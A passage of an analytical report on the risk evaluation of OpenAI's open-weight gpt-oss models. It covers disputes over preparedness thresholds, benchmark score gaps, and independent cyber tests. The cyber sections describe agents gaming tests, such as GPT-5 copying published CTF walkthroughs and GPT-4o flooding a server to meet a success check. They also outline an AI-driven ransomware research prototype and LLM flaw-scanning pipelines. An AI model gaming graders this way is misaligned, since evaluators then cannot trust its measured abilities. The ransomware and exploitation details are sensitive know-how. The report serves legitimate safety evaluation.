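According to METR, OpenAI counts nine of the 17 recommendations as adopted. The extra one is probably the request for criteria, because the model card lists "clarified the preparedness criteria" among the completed items. The card gives only combined totals for METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang, reporting that OpenAI acted on 11 of 22 recommendations, including 9 of 12 urgent ones. These totals conflict with METR's, because subtracting METR's share leaves the other two reviewers with five recommendations, six of them urgent. Either the reviewers' recommendations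 overlapped or OpenAI counted them differently, so the totals are only a rough guide to how much of the advice it took.

In November 2025 OpenAI wrote that the reviewers had pointed out "decision-relevant gaps" and that these "were addressed". That overstates the outcome, since METR had reported a month earlier that it still had concerns about the thresholds.

### The dispute over ProtocolQA

OpenAI rejected three urgent recommendations: to let models generate several attempts and pick the best in every test, to examine how far open models could fill in for closed ones that refuse, and to drop ProtocolQA from its thresholds. The reviewer who made the last recommendation, whom the card does not name, argued that ProtocolQA covers real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI answered that the test provided "a unique safety signal", that removing it would leave a major gap, and that broader changes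 to its criteria were out of scope for this release.

By METR's count, o3 fell short of experts on only one of four biology tests, ProtocolQA. Without that test, OpenAI would have had to treat o3 as High or explain why beating experts did not count. With the new TroubleshootingBench, the verdict no longer depends on a single dataset, but it still relies heavily on one skill, protocol debugging.

Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety claims, thought the evidence on o3 looked worse than METR's count suggested. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025), he noted that OpenAI described one of the four biology tests in its o3 report as close to saturation, and he found that o3 matched or substantially beat human experts on the other three. His count may differ from METR's because of ProtocolQA. METR reports that an earlier version of that test overestimated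 performance, and that OpenAI fixed it and reran every model. In the card, OpenAI mentions rerunning o3 with certain websites blocked, so some models may have been finding answers online. The correction helps OpenAI's case because it lowers scores on the test that matters most, but it also shows how easily a fault in one test could have changed the verdict.

Failing ProtocolQA would rule out High capability only if no model could meaningfully help a novice without passing it. That is arguably true, because a beginner's experiments will often go wrong, and an adviser that cannot work out why is of limited use, however much it knows about pathogens.

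But OpenAI sets the expert baseline at the level of a strong PhD scientist, while its definition of High requires only meaningful help to a novice. The median scientist in OpenAI's sample answered fewer than half the questions correctly, and most people would agree that such a scientist could help a beginner. A model could therefore score below the expert baseline and still be useful. However, a scientist can look at the experiment and often knows when to say "I'm not sure", whereas fine-tuned gpt-oss cannot see it and gets almost three in four of these questions wrong. The model's poor score makes High capability less likely but does not rule it out.

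### The unpublished thresholds

When METR asked for clear criteria, OpenAI replied that it decides through "a holistic process" based on test results, threat models, available safeguards and other factors. METR raised the matter again after the paper came out, and OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry. Pre-registering a threshold means writing down in advance which results would count as crossing it, so that nobody can change the threshold after seeing the scores. OpenAI did not tell METR what the thresholds were, why it had chosen them or how it had registered them.

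METR accepts that the holistic approach is consistent with the Preparedness Framework. The approach is also reasonable, because a fixed cut-off on an imperfect proxy test could wrongly rule High capability in or out. OpenAI concedes in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* that its assessments rest on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would make a bioweapon, and that they cannot definitively predict misuse. This is close to Greenblatt's view. But OpenAI gives the uncertainty there as a reason to prepare early, whereas it went ahead with gpt-oss despite it.

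Whether an outsider could check the verdict without the thresholds depends on how OpenAI combines the results, which it has not explained. It has published the scores and the human baselines, and for TroubleshootingBench it also says which baseline serves as the indicative threshold.

Fine-tuned gpt-oss beats the human baseline on three of the five biology tests in the model card (long-form questions, tacit knowledge and virology). Both it and o3 would count as High if a model had to beat the baseline on most of the tests, but neither would if it had to do so on all five. The result also depends on the choice of baseline. If the bar on tacit knowledge is the experts' pooled answers, fine-tuned gpt-oss passes only two of the five tests. OpenAI calls ProtocolQA "a required component" of its assessment, which suggests a rule closer to requiring all five, but it does not say that a poor score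 on that test is enough to rule out High capability.

An outsider can therefore confirm that the model scores below certain human scores, but only OpenAI can say whether those scores mark the boundary of High. OpenAI could publish its rule for High without revealing dangerous information, since a rule such as "above the 80th-percentile expert on every test" does not help anyone make a weapon.

METR would like developers to publish their thresholds and keep them unchanged from one model to the next. It recognises that new tests make this difficult and suggests, as a compromise, that developers share updated thresholds with the public or outside reviewers before running the tests. OpenAI introduced one such test, TroubleshootingBench, during the gpt-oss assessment, and outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI set the 36.4% threshold before or after seeing the models' scores.

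The cyber verdict also lacks a published threshold. Stein-Perlman pointed out that OpenAI cited its models' performance on professional-level hacking challenges as evidence of safety, although its Deep Research product solved 70% of them, and that it never said what score would be too high. OpenAI says in the gpt-oss card that it compares such scores with thresholds set by the Preparedness Framework, but the public framework gives no numbers for them. The missing numbers have caused less argument over gpt-oss, probably because no model could complete any of the simulated network attacks unaided.

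Such reports also omit other details that outsiders need. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared several developers' reports, including OpenAI's on o3, with a reporting standard called STREAM. All the reports were weak on example test questions and detailed elicitation conditions. Companies have a fair reason to keep some biology questions private, but that reason doesn't apply to the number of attempts a model had or the tools it could use.

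### How much proof a release needs

Greenblatt and OpenAI may disagree more about the standard of proof than about the model. By his estimate, gpt-oss-120b is 75% likely to be below High. That is enough if a developer only has to show that a model is probably below the threshold, but far too low if the developer has to rule out High capability.

Companies have sometimes used the stricter standard. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it turned on stronger protections because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make such weapons. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) quotes the company calling this a "precautionary and provisional action". OpenAI had reasoned similarly about ChatGPT agent. According to *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (2025),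 by late August 2025 several developers, including OpenAI, were saying that their strongest models might have dangerous biological capabilities and were relying on safeguards to contain them.

OpenAI could not put gpt-oss behind safeguards, so applying the stricter standard would probably have meant keeping the weights private. This gave it a strong incentive to find the evidence sufficient, which makes the missing thresholds matter more than they would for a closed model.

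### What the other reviewers have said

Neither SecureBio nor Daniel Kang appears to have said publicly whether OpenAI's verdict was sound. After reading the model card, Greenblatt guessed that the reviewers were mostly content with the quality of the tests once OpenAI had made its changes, but he could not tell whether they accepted OpenAI's conclusion.

SecureBio's view would be the most informative because it tested the fine-tuned model itself, but its findings are public only through OpenAI's documents. Contract terms may be part of the reason. OpenAI has published sample excerpts from its agreements with outside assessors, and these treat the outputs of unreleased models, and any work based on them, as confidential. Under terms like these, SecureBio would need written permission to publish its results on the unreleased fine-tuned model.

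OpenAI has since allowed more openness. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) summarises a full technical report on a later OpenAI model. SecureBio has published the full report on its own website, with all its benchmark scores and a description of its methods. SecureBio says it took suggestions from OpenAI on elicitation but kept control of how it ran the evaluation. No comparable report exists for gpt-oss.

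## The view that gpt-oss is weaker than its published scores

Greenblatt accepted that gpt-oss might be much less capable than its scores suggest. Other critics are sure it is. They say that OpenAI tuned the models to well-known benchmarks, that the models do worse on private or unusual tests, and that the models invent facts too often to be much use to anyone, including an attacker. Some of these critics conclude that the release was close to harmless.

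Much of this criticism came in short online posts soon after the release. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, collected many of them in *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News* (2025). A commenter called Isopropylpod said the models were "benchmaxxed", meaning trained to score well on benchmarks at the expense of everything else. The commenter said that even the larger model did worse than o4-mini and the largest Qwen models on private or unconventional tests, and often worse than Qwen models with about 30 billion parameters, but did not name the tests. Isopropylpod concluded that the larger model poses "next to zero risk because it just isn't very capable".

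Others complained about how little the models know. A user called Kalomaze wrote that gpt-oss-120b knows less about the world than a good model with 32 billion parameters, and guessed that OpenAI had trained it mostly on text written by other models. Another user, phil111, pointed to SimpleQA, a test of factual questions. OpenAI reports that gpt-oss-20b answers 6.7% of them correctly, while phil111 put two models of similar size, Gemma 3 27b and Mistral Small 24b, at 10 to 12%.

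Some early users disagreed. A programmer who posts as Taelin found gpt-oss-120b clearly better than Kimi K2, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3, and closer to o3 than to other open models. Taelin also noticed that high reasoning effort gave much better results, so users may disagree partly because they ran the model at different settings.

### CAISI's comparison with DeepSeek

CAISI has published more systematic figures, although it was not trying to check OpenAI's claims. President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed it to evaluate leading Chinese models, and on 30 September 2025 it published a comparison of three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4). The Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, announced the results as proof that American AI dominates, so any bias would probably have favoured gpt-oss.

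The evaluation used 19 benchmarks, 13 of which measured performance. Others tested how easily outsiders could hijack or jailbreak the models, and whether the models repeated Chinese government narratives. CAISI built some of the tests with universities and other federal agencies. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek* lists SWE-bench Verified, in which a model fixes real bugs in open-source software, and the science test GPQA among the public ones.

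Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, reported that CAISI ran the models' weights itself instead of using the developers' online services. That can only be true of gpt-oss and the DeepSeek models, because the weights of GPT-5 and Opus 4 are not public.

In December 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking, with a results table that includes gpt-oss. Three of the tests in the table also appear in OpenAI's model card. The third of these, MMMLU, is a general-knowledge test in 14 languages. All scores are percentages, and OpenAI's are for low, medium and high reasoning effort.

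| Test | CAISI, "gpt-oss" | OpenAI, gpt-oss-120b (low / medium / high) | OpenAI, gpt-oss-20b (low / medium / high) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 71.2 | 67.1 / 73.1 / 80.1 | 56.8 / 66.0 / 71.5 |
| MMMLU | 77.7 | 74.1 / 79.3 / 81.3 | 67.0 / 73.5 / 75.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 42.6 | 47.9 / 52.6 / 62.4 | 37.4 / 53.2 / 60.7 |

CAISI's scores are about 9 points lower on GPQA and 20 points lower on SWE-bench Verified than OpenAI's best scores for the larger model. But neither CAISI's announcement nor this table gives the model's size or reasoning effort. The MMMLU score of 77.7 suggests that CAISI ran gpt-oss-120b, since OpenAI's scores for gpt-oss-20b were lower at every reasoning effort.

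### Why CAISI's scores are lower

If CAISI did run the larger model, reasoning effort could explain most of the gap on two of the three tests. CAISI's GPQA and MMMLU scores are both within two points of OpenAI's medium-effort results. GPQA Diamond, the version OpenAI used, has 198 questions, so two points is about four questions.

Differences in the questions or the marking are unlikely to explain the lower GPQA score. Lambert and Brand (2025), in *Latest open artifacts (#15)*, a newsletter on open models, compared CAISI's results for DeepSeek with DeepSeek's own and found them close on GPQA and MMLU-Pro, another knowledge test. The cause was therefore probably specific to gpt-oss. The effort setting is the obvious candidate, though a mistake in handling the model's unusual chat format could have had a similar effect.

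Effort can't explain the SWE-bench Verified result, because CAISI's score is 5 points below even OpenAI's *low*-effort figure for gpt-oss-120b. The likely cause is the harness, the software that gives a model its tools, returns their output and decides when a run ends. Lambert and Brand found that CAISI's SWE-bench scores for DeepSeek were also far too low, and blamed a weak harness. CAISI largely agreed in its May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, where it noted that its scores on this test tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of its system prompt, harness and token limit. A token limit is likely to hurt a model most at high effort, when it writes a lot before acting.

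*In harmony with gpt-oss* (Mavrin, 2026) provides the best evidence on how much the harness matters. Mavrin set out to explain an even larger gap, between gpt-oss-120b's 26% on the public SWE-bench leaderboard and OpenAI's 62.4%. In the logs, the model called a file-editing tool named "apply_patch" 860 times, although the harness had no such tool. Mavrin suspected that the models called it because OpenAI had trained them with it.

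To find out which other tools the models would try to call, Mavrin gave gpt-oss-20b excerpts of reasoning from earlier runs, with no tools defined, and recorded its attempted calls. When asked to list its tools, the model also named more than 170, most of which it never used. Mavrin then built a harness that supplied the tools the model had tried to call. The harness also used OpenAI's own chat format, harmony, whereas most hosting software converts messages between harmony and a more common format. OpenAI says in the model card that using harmony correctly is critical to getting the best from the models.

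With this setup, gpt-oss-20b scored 60.4% on SWE-bench Verified at high effort and 53.3% at medium effort, close to OpenAI's published 60.7% and 53.2%. In the high-effort runs, Mavrin restarted any attempt that overflowed the model's memory, which may have raised the score a little, but the medium-effort runs matched OpenAI's figure just as closely without restarts. Mavrin did not rerun gpt-oss-120b, so its published 62.4% has not been confirmed in the same way. Even so, gpt-oss-20b in a suitable harness scored 18 points higher than CAISI's result for what was probably gpt-oss-120b.

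Tuning to benchmarks does not explain these gaps. CAISI, Mavrin and OpenAI all used the public weights or something very close to them. If OpenAI had trained the models to do well on GPQA or SWE-bench, they would do well on those tests for everyone. Mavrin's results do point to a narrower kind of overfitting, in which the models do badly without one particular message format and set of tools.

Reproducing a score also confirms only that OpenAI reported its result honestly. In *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026), OpenAI wrote that models had seen some of the benchmark's tasks in training and that many of the tests it audited rejected correct solutions. Some of the 60% could therefore reflect memory rather than skill.

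### Faulty hosting and unsuitable settings

Many outside testers paid a hosting company to run the models, and some hosts ran them badly. Håvard Ihle tested gpt-oss on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to various hosts. In results that Mowshowitz quotes, gpt-oss-120b scored 35.5% when OpenRouter chose the host and 40.2% when Ihle specified one called Fireworks. For gpt-oss-20b the figures were 30.0% and 35.9%. The larger model therefore scored about the same when OpenRouter chose the host as the smaller one did on Fireworks.

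*INTELLECT-3* (2025), a report on another open-weight model, describes similar trouble. The model's developers asked OpenRouter for gpt-oss-120b at high effort but could tell from the short answers that they were getting a lower effort level. After they moved to a different host, their scores differed only slightly from OpenAI's.

Other testers chose settings that were wrong for these models. In *Is GPT-OSS Good?*, Bi, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared eight open-weight models on ten benchmarks and ranked gpt-oss-120b last and gpt-oss-20b second to last. They gave gpt-oss-120b 66% on MMLU, the English general-knowledge test on which MMMLU is based. OpenAI reports 90.0% at high effort and 85.9% at low. Bi, Chen and colleagues also averaged their own measurements with published ones. If the 66% is an equally weighted average of OpenAI's 90% and their own measurement, they measured about 42%,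 on a test where guessing gets 25%.

The most likely cause is Bi and colleagues' usual limit of 2,000 tokens per answer, although they adjusted it for some tasks. OpenAI reports that gpt-oss-20b uses more than 20,000 tokens of reasoning on an average AIME problem, and a model that reaches the limit before it answers gets no credit. Bi and colleagues also penalised repetition, which may have disrupted long reasoning. They found that the smaller model beat the larger on all ten tests, whereas OpenAI's results generally show the opposite. Their finding more plausibly reflects a fault in the setup than a real difference between the models.

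### Signs of tuning to benchmarks

A fair test of whether gpt-oss is overfitted to familiar benchmarks would compare its scores on those with its scores on unfamiliar ones, under settings that suit the model. The available results weakly support the critics.

The testing company Artificial Analysis, which Willison (2025) quotes, placed gpt-oss-120b above o3-mini and below o4-mini and o3 on its combined index, the same order OpenAI gives. It also placed the model below two much larger models, DeepSeek R1-0528 and Qwen3 235B. This supports Isopropylpod's ranking but does not show that OpenAI's scores are inflated.

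*GPT OSS 120B*, from the testing company Vals AI, lists more uneven ranks. The model comes 13th of 88 on AIME, the mathematics competition, and 21st of 98 on a coding test, but 35th of 37 on a test of case law and 30th of 36 as a financial agent. These ranks look like those of a model built for famous benchmarks, but the shorter lists may contain mostly newer and stronger models, which would push gpt-oss down. The pattern also has exceptions, since gpt-oss-120b ranks near the middle on tests of tax and company finance, and lower than that on the very well-known MMLU-Pro.

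The model did badly on CORE-Bench Hard, which asks an agent to reproduce the results of published research from its code. A Princeton University leaderboard page, *GPT-OSS-120B (August 2025)*, lists scores of 11.1% with one agent harness and 8.9% with another. Neither harness was made for gpt-oss, so Mavrin's objection may apply here too.

Overfitting may also be common among open models. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis by the people who run WeirdML, found that the gap between open and closed models is almost twice as large on private benchmarks as on public ones. It warns that poor hosting may exaggerate the gap on private benchmarks. If most open models are overfitted, public benchmarks make gpt-oss look too strong relative to closed models, but perhaps not relative to other open models.

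The unfamiliar tests most relevant to danger are the unpublished ones in biology, and gpt-oss's scores did not collapse on them. It outscored other open-weight models on TroubleshootingBench, which is the opposite of what we would expect if it were overfitted. However, OpenAI wrote and ran that test itself, so the result isn't conclusive.

### How often the models invent facts

The complaint that gpt-oss invents facts has firmer support, because the figures come from OpenAI. OpenAI tested the models without web access on SimpleQA and on PersonQA, which asks about people. A model can answer correctly, answer wrongly or decline, and OpenAI calls the share of wrong answers the hallucination rate.

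| Model | SimpleQA correct | SimpleQA wrong | PersonQA correct | PersonQA wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 16.8% | 78.2% | 29.8% | 49.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 6.7% | 91.4% | 15.5% | 53.2% |
| o4-mini | 23.4% | 75.0% | 35.6% | 36.1% |

On SimpleQA, gpt-oss-120b declined only 5% of the questions, so it almost always guessed when it did not know. But o4-mini did nearly as badly, and OpenAI still thought that model was close to High capability in biology, so gpt-oss-120b's hallucination rate shouldn't reassure anyone much. The gap between the two models is wider on PersonQA, though knowing about people has little to do with making a weapon. The smaller gpt-oss model's 91% hallucination rate is better evidence that it would be a poor adviser.

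OpenAI expects a smaller model to know less and says that browsing tends to reduce invented facts. An attacker could add browsing, but as a user called Teortaxes pointed out, a model also has to recognise when it needs to look something up, and these models tend to be confident when they are wrong.

### Whether a weaker model is a safer one

Isopropylpod's conclusion also depends on the assumption that a generally weak model can't do much harm. One problem with this is that many of the low scores came from poor setups. An attacker can choose the best setup available, and Mavrin has published the harness for anyone to use. A reproduced high score is therefore better evidence of what a skilled attacker could do than several low scores from unsuitable software.

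Poor setups matter more for a novice, who may use the cheapest host and never learn that the reasoning effort is too low. The protection that poor setups provide has probably shrunk since August 2025. By that October, Lambert and Brand described the difficulties of running gpt-oss as a problem of its first weeks, and they were hearing very good reports of the models from users.

The other problem with this view is that causing harm may require only narrow skills. Critics describe a model that is good at science, mathematics and code but ignorant of most other things, and an attacker has little use for general knowledge such as song lyrics or celebrity biographies. In CAISI's table, gpt-oss scored below DeepSeek V3.1 on all six tests outside cybersecurity but above it on both cyber tests, which shows that a model can be weaker in most areas without being weaker in all of them.

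The critics' argument is strongest for laboratory work, where a beginner who follows advice the model made up may lose weeks before suspecting it, and may never find out which part was wrong.

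## What independent cyber tests found

Outside groups can measure hacking skill more easily than laboratory skill, and several have published results for gpt-oss since its release. CAISI gave it hacking puzzles and known software flaws to exploit. Researchers at New York University had it run ransomware on machines they already controlled, and security researchers asked it to find flaws in real source code. All of these groups tested the unmodified models, and none used a cyber range.

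### CAISI's benchmark scores

The table CAISI published in December 2025 covers two cyber benchmarks. One is Cybench, which consists of capture-the-flag challenges from past human hacking competitions. The agent can run shell commands and Python code to solve them.

CVE-Bench is closer to a real attack. The agent has to write a working exploit for a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of known software flaws, and use it against a server that runs the flawed software. To prove the exploit works, the agent has to cause a particular effect, such as creating a certain file on the server or making the server stop responding. According to its account of cheating in agent tests, CAISI uses its own unpublished version, which mixes tasks from the public benchmark with private ones. CAISI lists 40 tasks for Cybench and 15 for its version of CVE-Bench.

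| Model | Cybench (% solved) | CVE-Bench (% solved) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 73.5 | 65.6 |
| gpt-oss | 49.5 | 42.2 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 46.9 | 66.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 40.0 | 36.7 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 40.0 | 50.5 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 35.5 | 36.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 16.7 | 26.7 |

On Cybench, GPT-5 leads gpt-oss by nine or ten tasks, and gpt-oss leads Opus 4 by one. On CVE-Bench, gpt-oss trails Opus 4 by almost four tasks out of 15. So gpt-oss roughly ties with Opus 4 on puzzles and does clearly worse at attacking real software. This fits the critics' view that gpt-oss looks best on puzzle-like tests, though 15 tasks are weak evidence.

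CAISI does not give the number of attempts or a margin of error for these scores, though it did for some cyber results in its later report on GLM-5.2, another Chinese model. It presumably averaged over repeated attempts, because 49.5% of 40 tasks is 19.8, which is not a whole number. For example, 99 successes in 200 attempts (five per task) would give exactly 49.5%, and 19 successes in 45 attempts (three per task) would give 42.2% on CVE-Bench.

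Repeating the same tasks does not remove the uncertainty that comes from having so few of them. A rough 95% margin of error, if a model either always or never solves a given task, is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here p is the score and n is the number of tasks. For gpt-oss, the margin is about 15 points on Cybench and 25 on CVE-Bench. The true margins are probably smaller, because some tasks will be neither certain successes nor certain failures. Margins for comparisons between models are smaller still, because all the models faced the same tasks. Even so, gpt-oss's lead over DeepSeek V3.1 on CVE-Bench is less than one task and means very little.

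### Why OpenAI's scores are not comparable

OpenAI's CTF scores are pass@12, which counts a challenge as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeds. CAISI's appear to be averages over single attempts. An average of 49.5% is compatible with very different pass@12 scores. The pass@12 score would be about 50% if gpt-oss always solved the same half of the tasks, but almost 100% if it had an even chance of solving each task on every attempt.

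The challenges and the software around the model also differ. Even scores on benchmarks with the same name can be far apart. *Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025) cites OpenAI's CVE-Bench score for GPT-5 at launch as 40%, against CAISI's 65.6%. A reader who compared OpenAI's figure for GPT-5 with CAISI's for gpt-oss would wrongly conclude that gpt-oss was better at hacking.

CAISI's table also leaves out o3, so it can't be used to check OpenAI's finding that gpt-oss scores slightly below o3 on CTFs.

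The settings that probably lowered CAISI's other scores for gpt-oss, such as reasoning effort and a weak harness, may have lowered these too. A tight budget may also have lowered them, because a model that runs out of budget before finishing a task scores zero whatever its skill. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) ran newer models on Cybench three times per challenge. The open-weight DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 76.1% of the challenges with a limit of $0.80 per attempt and 86.4% with a limit of $2.10. The paper did not test gpt-oss.

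### Answers found online and other shortcuts

Contamination can inflate scores, since competitors often publish solutions to CTF challenges after a competition ends. CAISI searched its old test records with a language-model tool and had people check the results. GPT-5 had solved three Cybench challenges by finding the answer online, and o3 had solved one that way. In CAISI's example, GPT-5 downloaded a published walkthrough, searched it for text in the flag format, and submitted what it found.

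CAISI searched the Cybench records of other models, including Opus 4, o4-mini and DeepSeek R1-0528, and found no successful case of this. It does not list gpt-oss among them. However, OpenAI's fine-tuned gpt-oss rarely used a browser on hacking tasks even when it had one, so the stock model probably gained little this way.

Answers available online don't explain GPT-5's lead either. If GPT-5 had solved three tasks only because of them, its score without those successes would fall by 7.5 points to 66%, still well ahead of gpt-oss.

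Agents can also find answers inside the test itself. CAISI found that it had accidentally left one Cybench flag in a configuration file that the agents could open. On CVE-Bench, several models caused the required effect without exploiting the intended flaw. GPT-4o, for example, was supposed to write a request that would trap a server in an endless loop. Instead, it kept sending the server random data until the server stopped responding, and the scoring program counted this as a success.

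At least three of the 15 CVE-Bench tasks had loopholes that more than one model found. Each task is worth 6.7 points, so a model that exploited three loopholes every time could gain 20 points without the skill the benchmark is meant to measure. It is unknown whether any of gpt-oss's 42.2% came from these loopholes. Flooding a test server shows little about the ability to exploit software flaws, although an attacker who only wants to take a server down may not care which method works.

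Cutting off the internet does not stop a model from using answers it has already seen in training. Kassianik and colleagues found that some models could answer many questions from a public security exercise without looking at the evidence. Cybench is public too, and its challenges come from past competitions.

All these shortcuts make a model look more capable than it is. If gpt-oss benefited from them, CAISI's scores overstate its skill, which would support OpenAI's claim. Poor settings are a more serious problem for anyone trying to rule out High capability, because they hide a model's skill.

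### The Lyptus time-horizon study

Lyptus Research, an AI safety research organisation, measured models' hacking skill by their time horizon, which is easier to interpret than a percentage. A model's time horizon is the time a human expert needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the study used 291 tasks and had help from ten professional security experts. The tasks came from seven existing benchmarks, including Cybench, CVE-Bench and NYU CTF, and from a new set.

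Lyptus did not measure gpt-oss. The only recent open-weight models in its study were DeepSeek V3.1 and GLM-5, according to the list in *Import AI 452* (Clark, 2026). Lyptus estimated that GLM-5, released in 2026, was 5.7 months behind the best closed models. It also found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so a model that far behind the trend can handle tasks about half as long as the best models can.

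That lag may not apply to gpt-oss, an older model from a different developer. Two months before gpt-oss came out, Peters estimated that the best models had a time horizon of about six minutes. If gpt-oss was no better than those models, its horizon by the same method would have been six minutes or less. The estimate is very rough because Peters gave each model only one attempt per task and relied heavily on AI to estimate how long people would take.

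The newer study also shows how much a test's token limit affects the result. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex had a time horizon of 3.1 hours with two million tokens per task and 10.5 hours with ten million.

### The ransomware prototype

In August 2025 the security company ESET found PromptLock, ransomware that used gpt-oss-20b to write its malicious code. Ransomware locks or steals a victim's files and demands payment. Infosecurity Magazine reported that ESET called PromptLock the "first known AI-powered ransomware" but had not seen it in any real attack. It turned out to be a research prototype from New York University, according to OECD's *NYU Researchers Develop AI-Powered Ransomware Prototype* (2025), and Splunk's *PromptLock PoC Ransomware* also traces it to an academic study.

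In *Ransomware 3.0*, Raz, Udeshi and colleagues (2025) tested both gpt-oss models on three kinds of machine: a personal computer, a company server and a small computer standing in for an industrial controller. They ran ten trials on each kind. Every machine held between 200 and 500 files, including ten sensitive ones that the researchers had planted.

The prototype contains plain-language instructions instead of finished malicious code. Once started, it runs without human intervention. At each stage, it prompts the model to write the necessary code, runs that code, and lets the model correct errors. The model surveys the machine, identifies sensitive files, selects whether to steal, encrypt or destroy them, and writes a ransom note.

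Both models could complete most of this task. gpt-oss-120b identified 69% of the planted files and gpt-oss-20b 63%. Both did much worse on the industrial controller, where the important files were often technical settings rather than obviously private information. The models nearly always chose the action that the researchers considered right for the machine, and the chosen action worked on 96% of the files that the larger model had picked and 90% of those that the smaller one had picked.

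The two models failed in different ways. gpt-oss-120b often refused to write code that would read out private files, and succeeded at that step in only 23% of trials, against 93% for gpt-oss-20b. The stock model never refused a cyber task in OpenAI's tests, probably because a CTF looks like an exercise rather than a crime. gpt-oss-20b made more mistakes. It wrote correct encryption code in only one of the eight trials in which its code ran successfully, while gpt-oss-120b always got it right.

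The setup may have held both models back. Raz and colleagues limited the models to about 8,000 tokens at a time, but OpenAI's models can use more than that reasoning through a single hard problem. Raz and colleagues also don't report which reasoning effort they used. A better setup might have produced fewer errors, especially from the smaller model.

The prototype starts on a machine that the attacker has already broken into. Raz and colleagues deliberately left out how the attacker gets in, gains higher access rights, spreads to other machines, stays on the network and avoids security software. Those steps are some of the hardest parts of a real operation and make up most of what a cyber range tests. People also designed the sequence of stages and wrote the instructions for each. The experiment therefore shows that gpt-oss can write short programs and adapt them to the machine it is on,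 which is a much smaller achievement than planning an attack.

Raz and colleagues argue that such a system could still change the economics of crime. One complete run used about 23,000 tokens, which they estimate would cost $0.70 at GPT-5's prices and almost nothing with a model on the attacker's own hardware. Criminals could then tailor attacks to small victims who are not worth a human operator's time. This argument is serious because OpenAI's definition of High covers models that remove bottlenecks to scaling up attacks. But conventional ransomware already encrypts files without an operator, and Raz and colleagues did not measure how much time or money the model would save criminals. They also tested no other models, so their results can't show whether gpt-oss made anything newly possible.

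### Finding flaws in real code

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its restricted model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws. About two days later, the security company AISLE responded with tests of much smaller models. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort gave the models code containing some of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. AISLE sells a system for finding and fixing flaws, so it had a commercial interest in showing that the system around a model matters more than the model.

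Fort's main examples were a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, which lets an attacker take over a machine remotely, and a subtler 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD. Each model got the relevant piece of code and answered in one reply, without tools. The FreeBSD detection tests on original and repaired code used three runs each. Fort assigned the letter grades.

| Task | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b |
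|---|---|---|
| Find the FreeBSD flaw | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Recognise the repaired FreeBSD code as safe | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Reason about exploiting the FreeBSD flaw | A | B |
| Explain the OpenBSD flaw | A+ | C |
| Recognise harmless code that looks vulnerable | wrong | right |

On the OpenBSD flaw, gpt-oss-120b was the only one of eight models to work out the whole chain of errors. These results avoid one weakness of Cybench, because the models could not have learned the answers from Anthropic's announcement of the flaws. Anthropic made it eight months after OpenAI released gpt-oss, and the models had no browser. The harmless-code test, however, comes from a well-known public collection that Fort thinks is almost certainly in the training data of large models.

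But Fort had already done much of the work by choosing the right piece of code. For FreeBSD, the models were also told what the code did and which input came from the network. Fort says the tests don't show open models finding and weaponising flaws on their own, and *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* complains that people cited the tests as if they did. None of the eight models found the method Mythos used to fit its attack into the limited space available, though some suggested alternatives that nobody tested.

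Recognising a flaw may also be easier than triggering it. In *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks*, García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues (2026) used CyberGym, a benchmark that gives an agent a program's source code and a description of a flaw. The agent has to produce an input that crashes the flawed version but not the repaired one. They ran twelve configurations of Qwen models on ten tasks, three times each. Almost every run they examined, including those that failed, correctly identified the flawed function and what was wrong with it. Success depended on whether the model could turn that diagnosis into a working input. They did not test gpt-oss, but if the same holds for it, Fort's detection scores are weak evidence of its ability to attack.

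AISLE then tried a harder version of the task. Its *System Over Model* describes a simple scanner that goes through whole codebases file by file, and reports that the scanner repeatedly found the FreeBSD flaw with models as small as gpt-oss-20b.

An independent tester ran the same scanner with gpt-oss-20b on about 50 FreeBSD files, or 20,000 lines of code. According to *System Over Model, Tested*, the model flagged 173 possible flaws, and the scanner's checks confirmed 21 of them. The 21 did not include the real flaw, which the scanner dropped because the model had judged it valid in one round of checking and uncertain in the other two.

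When the tester repeated the checking stage, the flaw survived in 11 of 14 attempts. False alarms were the bigger problem. The tester added a stage in which the same model judged whether an attacker could reach each flaw. This cut the 21 findings to four and kept the real flaw when it was included. The tester also found that gpt-oss-20b could tell the flawed FreeBSD code from the repaired version, which it had failed to do in all three of Fort's runs. Prompts and chance make a large difference to these results.

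The whole project, including runs with another model, cost about $12. An attacker could afford to repeat such scans many times, but someone would still have to sort the findings and build an exploit. The tester chose a part of FreeBSD known to contain a serious flaw. Searching a codebase without that knowledge would probably produce many more false alarms for each real flaw.

### Whether the results contradict OpenAI

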